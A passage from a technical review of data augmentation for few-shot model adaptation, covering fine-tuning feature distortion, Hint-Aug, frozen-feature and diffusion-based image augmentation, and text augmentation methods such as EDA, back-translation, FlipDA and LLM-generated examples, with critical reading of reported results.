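With few examples, the overfitting term makes the bound useless. For a finite set $\Theta$ of possible classifiers, the term is $\sqrt{(\log|\Theta| + \log(1/\beta))/2n}$, where $n$ is the number of independent examples and $\beta$ is the chance that the bound fails. A ten-class linear classifier on CLIP has 5,120 weights. If each takes 16 bits, $\log|\Theta|$ is about 56,800, and with 160 labelled images the term is about 13, though an error rate can't exceed 1. Augmented copies don't reduce the term,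 because crops of the same image are not independent examples.

The experiments are stronger than the theorem. The student reached 46.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 65.1% on ImageNet-R, well above earlier methods. The paper calls these figures robust accuracy, but they measure accuracy under natural shift, without an attacker. The student also trained on all of ImageNet and gained from a teacher that had learned more. But in few-shot adaptation, the foundation model is usually the model being adapted, so a developer would need some other source of new variation.

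### How fine-tuning distorts features

Augmentation determines which inputs the model trains on, but the damage from fine-tuning also depends on which weights the training changes. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analyse a model with two linear layers, $f(x) = v^\top B x$, where $B$ stands for the pretrained backbone and $v$ for the new classifier on top, called the head. Fine-tuning usually starts the head at random or at zero and then trains both layers together.

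The gradient of the loss with respect to $B$ is a combination of the training inputs, so training changes the features only in directions that those inputs cover. Features for an input orthogonal to all of them keep their pretrained values. But changes to the head affect every input, and because the head has adapted to the changed features, it does not fit the unchanged ones.

A two-dimensional example shows the process. Let the pretrained features be $B = (1, 1)$ and the correct rule be $2x_1 + 2x_2$, so that a head of $v = 2$ would be correct on every input. All the training inputs lie along the first axis, and the head starts at 0. To fit them, training has to make the product of $v$ and the first feature weight $b$ equal to 2. With small steps and the same learning rate for both, $v$ and $b$ grow together while $v^2 - b^2$ keeps its starting value of −1. They stop at about $v = 1.25$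 and $b = 1.60$. The model is now exactly right on the first axis, but on the second axis, where the feature weight is still 1, it predicts $1.25x_2$ instead of $2x_2$.

Stopping early wouldn't help, since the head rises from 0 to 1.25 and never passes through 2. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that when the pretrained features are good and the starting head is far from the right one, fine-tuning has a positive error outside the span of the training data throughout training. Training only the head on fixed features does much better there. If the pretrained features are poor, the guarantee no longer holds, and fine-tuning can do better because it can repair the features.

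Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to train the head first, with the backbone fixed, and then fine-tune both. In the example, the first stage finds $v = 2$, which brings the training error to zero, so the second stage leaves the features unchanged. The proof covers only perfect pretrained features, for which training the head alone would have been enough, and they call it a "first cut result". They could not prove an upper limit on the error for imperfect features, although head-first training did raise average OOD accuracy in their experiments.

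In the same paper's experiment on animal photographs, fine-tuning a real network moved its features by an average of 0.0188 for test images like the training data and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The features moved less for shifted images, as predicted, but the difference is small, and in the linear theory an input outside the span of the training data wouldn't move at all. Deep networks share weights across very different inputs, so a change made for one image also affects others. Head-first training reduced both movements to about 0.001. These results support head-first training as a remedy more firmly than they support the theory's exact explanation.

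Kumar and colleagues used training sets of 20,000 images or more, but they note that a few-shot training set may not even cover the directions of its own distribution. Ordinary test images would then have the same mismatch as shifted ones. They also cite earlier work in which head-only training could beat fine-tuning even on ordinary test data when there were very few examples, while fine-tuning won on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class.

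Yet in the 16-shot comparison by Wang and colleagues, full fine-tuning did slightly better than a linear classifier under natural shift and slightly worse on clean images, the reverse of the pattern the theory describes. This is probably because the backbone's learning rate was a thousand times smaller than the head's. With that ratio, the head in the example above ends at 1.996 instead of 1.25, and the distortion almost disappears.

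## Image augmentation tested with a few examples per class

Correctly labelled extra data can, in theory, make a model worse, and Yu, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *Hint-Aug* that standard image augmentation sometimes does so in few-shot adaptation. They adapted ViT-Base, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, to five datasets of food, pets, cars, flowers and aircraft, with 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 training images per class. They kept the backbone fixed and trained adapters, LoRA or visual prompts (trainable vectors fed into the network alongside the image). They reported only clean accuracy, averaged over three runs, so their results bear on whether augmentation helps a model learn from few images, not on whether it makes the model robust to shift or attack.

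The standard recipe combined random colour changes, RandAugment and random erasing, which blanks out part of the picture. On the aircraft dataset, where many classes are similar models of aeroplane, the recipe scored 5.55 points lower than no augmentation. Across the five datasets, neither option was reliably better.

Yu and colleagues think that random changes easily produce unrealistic images, especially in fine-grained datasets, where the classes differ only in small details, and that these images do more harm when there are few real ones to counterbalance them. This is plausible, but the experiments test it only indirectly. They compare accuracy with and without the recipe, and don't measure how realistic the altered images were or whether the least realistic ones lowered accuracy. Random erasing might instead have covered the engines that distinguish two aircraft, leaving a fairly realistic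 image that nobody could label. Or the altered images might have needed more than the 100 epochs of training used in every run.

Simple augmentation can also help a lot. *PhaseCLIP* (2026) measured how cropping and flipping affect few-shot classification of remote-sensing images. The gain reached 7.08 points with one image per class on one dataset and 8.67 points with four on another. It mostly shrank to about zero with more images, but the hardest dataset still gained 1.64 to 5.38 points at 16 and 32 images per class. A photograph taken from above has no natural left or right, so a flipped copy is as realistic as the original. The choice of augmentation therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of examples.

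### How Hint-Aug chooses and alters a patch

Yu and colleagues' method, Hint-Aug, changes one small part of each training image. Because the pretrained weights stay fixed, it can compare the model being tuned with the original.

ViT-Base cuts an image into 196 patches, and its attention weights determine how much each patch contributes to the processing of the others. Hint-Aug looks at one layer and at the patch in the centre of the image, and adds up the attention that the centre gives to every patch $j$. Let $s_j^P$ be this score in the pretrained model and $s_j^T$ the score in the model being tuned. Hint-Aug treats the image as overfitted if

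$$\sum_j |s_j^P - s_j^T| \;\ge\; 0.1 \sum_j |s_j^P|$$

It then selects the patch whose score has changed most. If that change is below the threshold, it selects the patch with the highest score instead.

The idea came from a tuning run in which accuracy fell from 64.37% a fifth of the way through training to 61.55% at the end. By then, the model attended strongly to patches that the pretrained model had ignored, including plain black background in a photograph of a cheese plate. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a few attention maps but don't measure how often the selected patches are irrelevant to the class.

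The second step alters the selected patch so that the model becomes less sure of the correct class. Hint-Aug first builds a table $C$ of which classes the model tends to confuse. The entry $C_{i,y}$ adds up the model's raw scores for class $i$ over the images whose label is $y$, measured from the lowest score each image receives. For an image with label $y$, the target gives every wrong class $i$ the value

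$$t_i = \frac{C_{i,y}}{\sum_{j \ne y} C_{j,y}}$$

and gives the correct class zero. A single gradient step, like one step of PGD, then changes the patch's pixels by up to $\epsilon = 0.001$ to bring the model's output closer to the target. The image keeps its original label, so the model has to learn to separate the class from the ones it resembles. On the pets dataset, for instance, the average entry in $C$ was 4.94 among cat breeds and 3.96 between cats and dogs, so a cat's target leans towards other cats.

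Yu and colleagues compared this target with three alternatives on the food dataset, using adapters. The figures are clean accuracy.

| What the perturbation does | 4 images per class | 8 images | 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the whole image | 57.49% | 66.04% | 70.78% |
| Moves one patch away from the correct class | 59.21% | 67.36% | 71.58% |
| Moves one patch towards a random wrong class | 62.35% | 69.14% | 73.85% |
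| Moves one patch towards easily confused classes | 64.92% | 71.04% | 74.90% |

The choice of target mattered most when data was scarcest. The proposed target beat the untargeted patch attack by 5.71 points with four images per class and by 3.32 points with 16. With eight images per class, the same setup without either step of Hint-Aug reached 66.25%, slightly better than when the whole image was perturbed. Adversarial training usually perturbs the whole image, though its aim is robust accuracy.

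Another ablation, again with adapters and eight images per class, tested patch selection and perturbation separately. On the food dataset, choosing the patch by attention and applying ordinary augmentation to it raised accuracy from 66.25% to 68.53%. Applying the targeted perturbation to a randomly chosen patch raised it to 70.52%, and combining the two steps raised it to 71.04%. The results had the same order on the pets and cars datasets, so the perturbation contributed more than the search for overfitted patches. Accuracy was almost the same whether one, two or three patches were altered, but altering all of them lowered the average over the five datasets by 1.70 points.

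Yu and colleagues describe the perturbation as adding features that the pretrained model has learned. This is hard to take literally. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in a 256-level image. With a limit ten times smaller, Hint-Aug still reached 70.15% on the food dataset. As the formulas are printed, the target is also nearly flat, because the values $t_i$ sum to 1 and then pass through a softmax. With the food dataset's 101 classes, no wrong class can get more than 2.6% of the target probability, while the correct class gets about 1%. Hint-Aug may therefore work mainly by keeping the model from becoming too confident about a few patches, while adding little new visual content.

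The headline gain of up to 32.91 points over the standard recipe is also unrepresentative, because it comes from the pets dataset with visual prompts and one image per class. The largest gains with adapters and LoRA were 6.10 and 6.17 points, and the smallest gain in any setting was 0.04. On the food and pets datasets with adapters or LoRA, Hint-Aug with eight images per class beat the standard recipe with twelve by 0.73 to 2.22 points, which is a more useful result for someone paying for labels.

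### Altering features while the backbone stays fixed

When the backbone doesn't change, a developer can run each training image through it once, store the resulting features and train only a small classifier on them. Bär, Houlsby and colleagues (2024) augmented these stored features in *Frozen Feature Augmentation for Few-Shot Image Classification*. Their main model was a large vision transformer pretrained on nearly three billion labelled images. Its features form a 14 by 14 grid with 1,024 numbers, or channels, at each position. They rescaled these numbers to between 0 and 1, applied an image operation, reversed the rescaling, and trained a small attention layer and a classifier on the result.

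The operations keep their image names but act on features. "Brightness" adds a random number to the features, and "posterize" rounds them more coarsely. Bär and colleagues tested 18 operations on ImageNet. The table shows the classifier's clean accuracy without augmentation and how many points some of the operations changed it by.

| Alteration of the features | 1 image per class | 5 images | 10 images | 25 images |
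|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 78.8% | 80.9% | 83.2% |
| Brightness, one shift for all channels | +4.8 | +1.1 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Brightness, separate shift and scaling per channel | +6.1 | +1.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Posterize | +3.7 | +0.8 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Contrast | +2.8 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Crop | +3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rotation | −1.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Mixup | −1.4 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

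All five geometric operations (rotation, and shearing or shifting along either axis) lowered accuracy at every number of examples per class. One likely reason is that rotating the feature grid of a photograph doesn't give the features of the rotated photograph, because the backbone has already mixed information across positions.

With one image per class, some of the gain from augmentation makes up for a weakness that a simpler classifier doesn't have. An ordinary linear classifier on the same backbone scored 66.5%, while the best augmented result, from brightness followed by posterize, was 65.6%. With five or more images per class, per-channel brightness beat the linear classifier, by 0.8 points at five images.

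On seven other datasets, per-channel brightness raised average accuracy by 4.4, 2.0, 2.6 and 1.0 points at 1, 5, 10 and 25 images per class. The gain was smaller than on ImageNet with one image per class, but larger with five or more. (The paper's introduction gives 3.2 points for five images, which doesn't match its detailed results.) The effect varied widely by dataset. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 43.5% with ten images per class, but on images from a simulated 3D environment it fell from 30.3% to 29.4% with five.

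Bär and colleagues used a separate labelled validation set to choose the strength of each alteration, the learning rate and the length of training. For ImageNet, this set had 12,811 images, while the training set with one image per class had 1,000. A developer with only a few labels couldn't tune the method this carefully and would probably gain less.

### Generated images

Flips, perturbed patches and shifted features all start from the few images at hand, but a diffusion model can produce pictures of things that none of them show. It has learned to turn random noise into an image in small steps, guided by a text prompt. The widely used Stable Diffusion learned this from hundreds of millions of captioned images. To augment a training set, a developer usually adds noise to a real image and uses the model to remove it, with a prompt that names the class. As more noise is added, the result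 goes from a near copy to a mostly new picture. The generated image normally keeps the original label.

Separate papers had tested these methods under different conditions. In *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) reimplemented seven of them and compared them under the same conditions, with five generated images for each real one. For fine-grained few-shot tasks, they used a ResNet-50 classifier pretrained on ImageNet. This model is smaller and less broadly trained than CLIP. The table gives clean accuracy with 1, 5 and 10 real images per class.

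| Augmentation | Birds: 1 | 5 | 10 | Aircraft: 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.20% | 52.24% | 69.94% | 10.21% | 32.26% | 52.64% |
| Mixup | 13.91% | 48.51% | 67.40% | 7.57% | 31.45% | 54.12% |
| CutMix | 12.45% | 35.47% | 59.49% | 6.62% | 24.00% | 43.70% |
| Real Guidance | 17.29% | 52.78% | 69.94% | 11.23% | 32.93% | 53.72% |
| Diff-Aug | 18.37% | 60.12% | 71.83% | 11.49% | 36.24% | 55.34% |
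| Diff-Mix | 24.03% | 63.41% | 73.56% | 12.16% | 40.59% | 59.37% |

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels accordingly. It lowered accuracy in all six settings, and Mixup lowered it in five. Real Guidance uses a diffusion model without fine-tuning it and changes each photograph only slightly. Diff-Aug first fine-tunes the diffusion model on the few real images and then changes them heavily. Diff-Mix does the same but also moves birds between backgrounds, for example by replacing the bird in a photograph with one of another species on the same branch.

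Diff-Mix gained over 11 points on birds with five images per class, but only about two points on aircraft with one image per class. DiffuseMix did better on that aircraft test, at 13.03%. It changes the style of a photograph, keeps part of the original and doesn't fine-tune the diffusion model. Fine-tuning on a single photograph per class is apparently not enough to teach the diffusion model what distinguishes one aircraft from another.

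For classifiers trained from scratch with 25 images of each type of blood cell, Real Guidance raised accuracy from 77.67% to 86.67%, while Diff-Mix lowered it to 70.44%. Li and colleagues' examples show that the fine-tuned diffusion model copied the general look of the cells but not the details of nucleus and staining that identify the type, so the generated images didn't match their labels.

When Li and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the newer version 3.5 in Diff-Aug, accuracy on birds with five images per class fell from 60.36% to 44.65%, below the result without augmentation. The new images looked sharper but lost details of plumage and beak. Li and colleagues fine-tuned both versions by the same procedure, so version 3.5 might do better with settings chosen for it.

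Fine-tuning the diffusion model isn't always necessary. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) left it unchanged and conditioned it on augmented versions of the real images as well as on text. The best version of this method matched or beat DA-Fusion, which trains part of the model. On a dataset of 102 flower types, that version was about 3% more accurate than any earlier method tested.

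For CLIP, the gain depends on whether the real examples guide the generation. *LoFT* (Kim, Alaniz et al., 2025) trained CLIP with LoRA on generated images alone. When the prompts contained only the class name, ImageNet accuracy rose from 66.6% zero-shot to between 69% and 70%, with either 50 or 1,000 generated images per class. The paper's own method fits a separate LoRA update of the diffusion model to each real image, then averages the updates for two images of the same class to generate images that share features of both. Starting from 16 real images per class, this method reached 71.02% with 50 generated images per class and 72.24% with 1,000, compared with 70.48% for training on the 16 real images alone.

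That last figure looks low. Wang and colleagues, who tuned their settings on a validation set, reached 74.29% in their 16-shot comparison by training the last four blocks of a CLIP model of the same size on real images. Using the real images better can therefore improve accuracy more than adding a million generated ones.

Accuracy varied much more between generation methods on specialised tasks. On satellite images, CLIP scored 47.6% zero-shot, 46.2% after training on images generated from class names, and 84.1% with DataDream, which fine-tunes the diffusion model on the real examples of each class. But much of that improvement could come from the real examples, which CLIP could also have learned from directly. A developer who can search the diffusion model's training data could instead retrieve real images from it. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) cites experiments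 in which images retrieved this way beat generated ones.

### Generated images under natural shift

Li and colleagues also measured out-of-distribution accuracy. They trained on 20 photographs per class from 345 classes, slightly more than the usual few-shot range, and tested on photographs, clip art, paintings, sketches and quick line drawings.

| Augmentation | Photographs | Clip art | Paintings | Sketches | Line drawings |
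|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.52% | 6.43% | 6.03% | 2.28% | 0.78% |
| DiffuseMix | 32.43% | 10.49% | 10.72% | 5.45% | 1.07% |
| GIF | 46.81% | 26.75% | 22.32% | 18.49% | 5.09% |
| Diff-Aug | 48.93% | 26.93% | 20.72% | 14.81% | 3.91% |
| Diff-Mix | 49.68% | 31.59% | 24.67% | 24.90% | 4.99% |

Every method improved accuracy on every kind of image. Accuracy on photographs also doubled with the best methods, so some of the OOD gain reflects a better classifier. That can't explain all of it, because Diff-Mix and Diff-Aug were within a point of each other on photographs but ten points apart on sketches, and GIF was less accurate than Diff-Aug on photographs but more accurate on sketches. GIF varies the wording of its prompts and adjusts the starting noise to get more diverse images, and Diff-Mix varies the backgrounds, so greater diversity may explain some of the difference.

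However, the prompts named the kind of image as well as the class. The classifier trained on no real sketches, but Li and colleagues knew that the test would include sketches and could prompt the diffusion model to generate them. The results therefore support augmentation against a shift that the developer can describe in words, but don't show whether it helps against an unexpected one. Accuracy on line drawings still stayed at about 5%, probably because the diffusion model is bad at producing them. CLIP would probably gain less than this classifier, since CLIP's pretraining data already includes many drawings and paintings.

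### When an altered image adds information

A comparison of Real Guidance and Diff-Mix shows that near copies of the training images improve accuracy very little. On birds with five images per class, Li and colleagues measured precision, which is how closely the generated images match real ones, and recall, which is how much of the variety among real images they cover. Real Guidance had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.05, and improved accuracy by half a percentage point. Diff-Mix had a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.36, and improved accuracy by 11 points. For common objects, whose classes the diffusion model has already learned, stronger changes to the originals were consistently better. On Caltech-101, a dataset of everyday objects, raising the noise level from 0.1 to 0.9 increased Real Guidance's accuracy from 54.96% to 65.38%.

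New content helps only if it is correct for the label, and how precise it has to be depends on the task. Li and colleagues tested this with 9,721 photographs of plants, animals and fungi labelled at several taxonomic levels. When the task was to name one of 810 species, all four generation methods reduced accuracy, from 41.88% to between 32.91% and 38.96%. When the task was to name one of 123 orders, which are broader groups, Diff-Mix raised accuracy slightly, from 54.96% to 55.42%. A generated image of a beetle can be correct for its order even if it doesn't match any particular species. The broader classes also had more photographs each, which makes the diffusion model easier to fine-tune, so label precision may not explain the whole difference.

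Alterations that add no outside information can still help by making the few examples harder to memorise. This probably explains the gains from shifting stored features, and perhaps those from Hint-Aug. Such gains tend to shrink as real examples are added. On ImageNet, the gain from per-channel brightness fell from 6.1 points with one image per class to 0.3 with 25. Diff-Mix instead gained most with five images per class on both birds and aircraft, and less with one or ten, because the diffusion model also needs some examples before it can draw the classes correctly.

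When more real images were available, they helped more than generated ones. On Caltech-101, Li and colleagues took a fifth of the real training images and added 20 generated images for each. A classifier trained from scratch on this set reached 49.58% accuracy. The full set of real images gave 54.33% without augmentation, although it was less than a quarter as large.

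## Text augmentation tested on pretrained language models

Around 2019, simple edits to training sentences improved small text classifiers that had no pretraining. In *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020) tested whether the same edits help pretrained models. They used BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, three language models with 108 to 125 million parameters, pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text. The six datasets covered sentiment, subjectivity, question types, sentence similarity and inference.

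One of their methods, Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), replaces some words with synonyms and randomly inserts, swaps or deletes others. The other method, back-translation through German, gave six versions of each sentence, and they kept the one that differed most from the original. The table shows how many points of accuracy the better method added, averaged over the datasets. The full training sets had between 3,900 and 8,700 examples. The last row comes from other researchers' earlier test of EDA on an LSTM, an older kind of network, with five partly different datasets.

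| Model | 500 examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +1.13 | +1.23 | +0.82 | +0.78 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | +0.56 | +0.02 | +0.22 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | −0.14 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.27 | +0.03 |
| LSTM without pretraining | +3.8 | – | +0.7 | – | +0.9 |

XLNet and RoBERTa gained almost nothing from augmentation, even though the comparison favoured it. Each augmentation method got as many tuning trials as the unaugmented model, and the table reports the better of the two methods. Much of BERT's gain came from a dataset where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. With 1,000 examples from that dataset, back-translation raised BERT's accuracy from 54.18% to 58.15% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.18% to 72.04%.

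### Why pretraining might replace the edits

Longpre and colleagues suggest that models already learn during pretraining what the edits are meant to teach. Synonym swaps train a classifier to treat "film" and "movie" as interchangeable, which a model pretrained on millions of sentences has probably learned already. Consistent with this, RoBERTa, which had more pretraining than BERT, gained less from the edits.

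They also looked at film reviews that RoBERTa classified correctly without augmentation but the LSTM classified correctly only with it. A hundred of these reviews contained 206 words that appeared in no other review, compared with an average of 116 for a hundred random reviews. So augmentation and pretraining both seem to help with rare words, which fits the explanation. But BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa differ in more than the amount of pretraining, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

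A direct test would be to pretrain copies of one model on different amounts of text, then fine-tune each copy with and without the edits. If the explanation is right, the edits should help less as the amount of pretraining text grows. They should still help on kinds of text that pretraining barely covered, if they supply wording the task needs.

### The same edits with ten examples per class

Few-shot adaptation uses far fewer than 500 examples, and augmentation appeared to help more in early experiments with less data. Kumar, Choudhary and Cho (2020), in *Data Augmentation Using Pre-trained Transformer Models*, trained BERT on 10 examples per class and added one altered copy of each. In classifying questions by type, back-translation raised accuracy from 48.56% to 66.16%.

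Kumar's group had stopped training the unaugmented model after eight epochs. In *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024) suspected that this was too few, so they tuned the learning rate and kept training until 50 epochs had passed without improvement on the validation set.

| Dataset | Eight epochs, no augmentation | Eight epochs, best augmentation | Longer training, no augmentation |
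|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 52.9 | 58.0 | 60.6 |
| Voice commands | 79.4 | 87.2 | 91.6 |
| Question types | 48.6 | 67.3 | 66.8 |

Longer training matched or beat the best augmentation on all three datasets, give or take half a point. (Piedboeuf and Langlais appear to have swapped the labels of the last two datasets, and the table corrects this. They usually report macro-F1, which averages a score for precision and recall over the classes, so those two rows may not be exactly comparable.)

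They then trained on about 10 or 20 sentences in total and compared the edits with plain copies of the same sentences. With 20 sentences, the average score over five datasets was 56.6 without augmentation, 57.6 with copies, 57.8 with EDA and 57.4 with back-translation. With 10 sentences, neither copies nor edits helped. Any gain from the edits seems to have come from extra training steps rather than new wording. However, as in some of the image experiments, the tuning relied on large validation sets, here of 460 to 872 sentences.

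Choi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *AutoAugment Is What You Need*, argue that such edits can help a strong model after all. They searched automatically for how often to apply each EDA operation, how many words to change and how much to soften the labels. With 100 training examples, DeBERTaV3, a newer model than BERT, averaged 78.6% accuracy over eight datasets without augmentation, 79.3% with EDA's default settings and 83.3% with the searched ones. With 500 examples, the search raised the average from 85.2% to 86.8%. The methods they compared against kept fixed settings, so some of the gain may come from searching and not from the edits. Longpre's group had avoided this problem by giving the unaugmented model an equal search. The negative result therefore still looks right for default edits, but showing that carefully tuned ones help would take a comparison with equal tuning.

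### Examples altered so that the label changes

All of these edits are meant to keep the label. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *FlipDA*, tried changing it on tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of harder language problems, with only 32 training examples per task. They first wrote one altered copy of each example by hand. In some copies they swapped words for similar ones and kept the label, and in others they made the smallest edit that would change it. For instance, one premise reports a case of rabies in Newfoundland, and the hypothesis is that a case of rabies was confirmed. Changing "rabies" to "smallpox" in the hypothesis makes it no longer follow from the premise.

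| Task | No augmentation | Label kept | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (RTE) | 68.11% | 67.63% | 76.05% |
| Entailment or contradiction (CB) | 81.55% | 82.14% | 91.07% |
| What a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 79.49% | 78.53% | 85.58% |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 78.21% | 78.55% | 77.68% |
| Cause or effect (COPA) | 90.33% | 91.33% | 90.33% |

Zhou's group conjectures that a changed label shows the model which part of the sentence determines the answer. With 32 examples, a model can fit the data with a shortcut, such as predicting entailment whenever the two sentences share many words. A near copy with the opposite label contradicts that shortcut, whereas a paraphrase with the same label usually doesn't. The group acknowledges that the copies were made by hand and are somewhat subjective.

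Automatic edits often change the correct label by accident. In one example, EDA deleted "rabies" from the premise, so the hypothesis no longer followed, but the training set still marked it as entailed. On RTE, EDA lowered the accuracy of a DeBERTa model with over a billion parameters from 81.95% to 77.38%. Correcting the wrong labels by hand raised it to 83.39%, while replacing the mislabelled copies with the originals gave 80.75%. Wrong labels therefore explain most of the drop, and with correct labels the altered sentences improved accuracy over training without EDA.

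FlipDA automates this in four steps:

1. Fine-tune a classifier on the 32 original examples.
2. Hide between 30% and 80% of the words in each example and put the rest into a template that states the desired answer, such as "Yes" or "No". T5, a pretrained model that is good at filling gaps, then completes the text. This produces ten candidates per example.
3. Score the candidates with the classifier. For each label $y'$ other than the original, take the set $S_{y'}$ of candidates that the classifier assigns to $y'$, and add the one it is most confident about:

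$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in S_{y'}} \hat{p}(y' \mid x)$$

4. Retrain the classifier on the originals and the selected candidates, usually including the best candidate that keeps the label.

Over eight tasks, FlipDA raised DeBERTa's average score from 77.36 to 80.23 and the smaller ALBERT's from 71.20 to 74.63. Every other method tested on DeBERTa, including EDA, back-translation and Mixup, lowered its average. This extends the negative result about ordinary edits to a much larger model and far smaller training sets. On the six tasks where label-changing and label-preserving examples were tested separately, label-changing examples alone added 1.98 points and label-preserving ones alone subtracted 0.42, but using both added 3.89.

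FlipDA's lead over the other methods may be somewhat inflated, because Zhou and colleagues tried about six settings of it on most datasets and left most of the other methods at fixed settings. FlipDA also depends on what T5 can write. T5 was bad at inventing new people or objects for the pronoun task, so Zhou and colleagues didn't flip labels there, and DeBERTa's accuracy on that task fell by 1.28 points. They call FlipDA "robust" because it doesn't greatly lower the score on any task or with either model, but they didn't test it under attack or natural shift.

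### A filter trained on the same few examples

FlipDA's classifier has to judge new examples after learning from only 32. Suppose T5 really changes the label in a share $g$ of its attempts, and the classifier judges a share $a$ of candidates correctly, whichever label they have. The share of accepted label-changing examples whose new label is correct is then

$$\frac{ga}{ga + (1-g)(1-a)}$$

Without augmentation, DeBERTa was right 82% of the time on RTE and ALBERT 61%. If T5 succeeded in 30% of its attempts (a made-up figure), 66% of the examples accepted by DeBERTa would have the right label, but only 41% of those accepted by ALBERT would, so ALBERT would retrain on mostly wrong labels.

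In practice FlipDA did better than this, raising ALBERT's accuracy on RTE from 61.40% to 70.67%, probably because it keeps only the most confident candidate and can discard texts that T5 itself wouldn't give the intended label. Neither check removes a classifier's confident errors. If the word "not" happens to coincide with non-entailment in the 32 examples, the classifier will accept new examples that follow this pattern, and retraining on them will strengthen its reliance on the pattern.

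The filter mattered more when the classifier was good. With DeBERTa, adding it to six versions of other augmentation methods raised the average score for five of them, including EDA, where the score rose from 75.12 to 77.86. With ALBERT, it helped only some methods on some tasks.

### Examples written by large language models

A large language model can write a new sentence for a class instead of editing an existing one. Piedboeuf and Langlais compared the two methods using GPT-3.5, adding about ten generated sentences for each real one and training BERT on the combined data. The scores below are averages over five datasets, using accuracy for two-class tasks and macro-F1 for the others.

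| Added to the training set | 10 real sentences | 20 real sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| GPT-3.5 paraphrases | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| New sentences from a task description | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| New sentences from a description and three examples | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| More real sentences | 66.1 | 70.7 |

Overall, generated new sentences helped and paraphrases barely did, but extra real sentences helped most. The effect varied widely by task. With 10 film reviews, sentences generated from three examples raised accuracy from 62.4% to 87.7%, more than real reviews did. GPT-3.5's training data includes many film reviews and may include this public dataset. On detecting irony in tweets, accuracy fell from 54.1% to 49.2%. The generated text may not resemble the irony people use on Twitter. However, extra real tweets also lowered the score on a four-class version of the task, so irony may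 just be hard to learn from so few examples.

Paraphrases may do slightly better than cheaper edits when labels are very scarce. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, fine-tuned small classifiers 267,300 times, starting from 5 to 100 real examples per class. In most settings, paraphrases from GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 were statistically indistinguishable from inserting words suggested by BERT, although the paraphrases cost about $5 and the insertions about $0.30 for the same number of examples. The paraphrases' advantage was clearest with 5 to 20 examples per class and smaller for RoBERTa, the best classifier in the study.

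Newer work also finds that augmentation helps most when data is scarce. In *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026), language-model augmentation had a small advantage over classical methods in sorting comments into 13 emotions with 1,000 training examples or fewer. With several thousand examples it did worse than classical methods, and language-model paraphrases did worse at every size. *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 72.12 with 10 examples per class, compared with 67.23 for SMOTE, which creates training points by interpolating between real ones. The gain was smaller at 50 examples per class. But SMOTE is a weak baseline here. On average across the experiments, it scored 0.64 points below no augmentation and 2.61 below the best filter, so filtered examples added about two points over no augmentation.

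There is a trade-off between diversity and correct labels, much as there was for generated images of birds and aircraft. In Cegin's study, manual checks found that all the sampled language-model paraphrases kept their label, but a paraphrase has the same meaning as its source. About 80% of the back-translated sentences were duplicates. At the other extreme, GPT-2 wrote fairly free continuations in the 2020 experiments by Kumar and colleagues, and a classifier trained on the full dataset assigned the intended question type to only 61% of them. BART, which rewrote hidden spans of real questions, scored 80% on this check, and back-translation scored 95%. Yet BART gave the most accurate final classifier, at 67.30%, compared with 66.16% for back-translation and 54.29% for GPT-2. More variety apparently made up for some label errors, but GPT-2 made too many.

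The 2026 filtering method keeps generated sentences whose vectors lie close to real examples of the same class, because many raw candidates fell among other classes or far from any class. With only 10 real examples, though, such a filter can't easily distinguish a mislabelled sentence from a correct one of a kind missing from those examples. *TARDiS* (2025) also argues that few-shot data is too scarce for checking generated examples, and uses a language model to rewrite doubtful ones to fit their class. The language model draws on more information about language than the filter does, but not necessarily more about how a particular dataset defines its classes. Using several generators also adds variety, and in initial experiments for *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025), data from several language models worked better than data from one.

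These gains are in accuracy or F1, not in accuracy under attack or natural shift. They also mostly concern small classifiers that are cheap to run. A developer who can afford to use the large model on every input may not need a small classifier at all, a comparison that Piedboeuf and Langlais left for later. Newer models could probably write label-changing examples more reliably than T5, but neither Cegin's group nor Piedboeuf and Langlais compared changed labels with preserved ones, so the case for flipping still rests mainly on the 2021 experiments. (Generated attacks for training safety filters are a separate use of the same ability.)

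### Few-shot language models under attack

In *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, Nookala, Verma and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy under attack for different fine-tuning methods, but not for text augmentation. They trained ALBERT on 64 examples per class for six tasks, then tested it on ordinary sentences and on AdvGLUE, a collection of sentences altered by 14 attack methods. People had checked that the original labels still fit the altered sentences.

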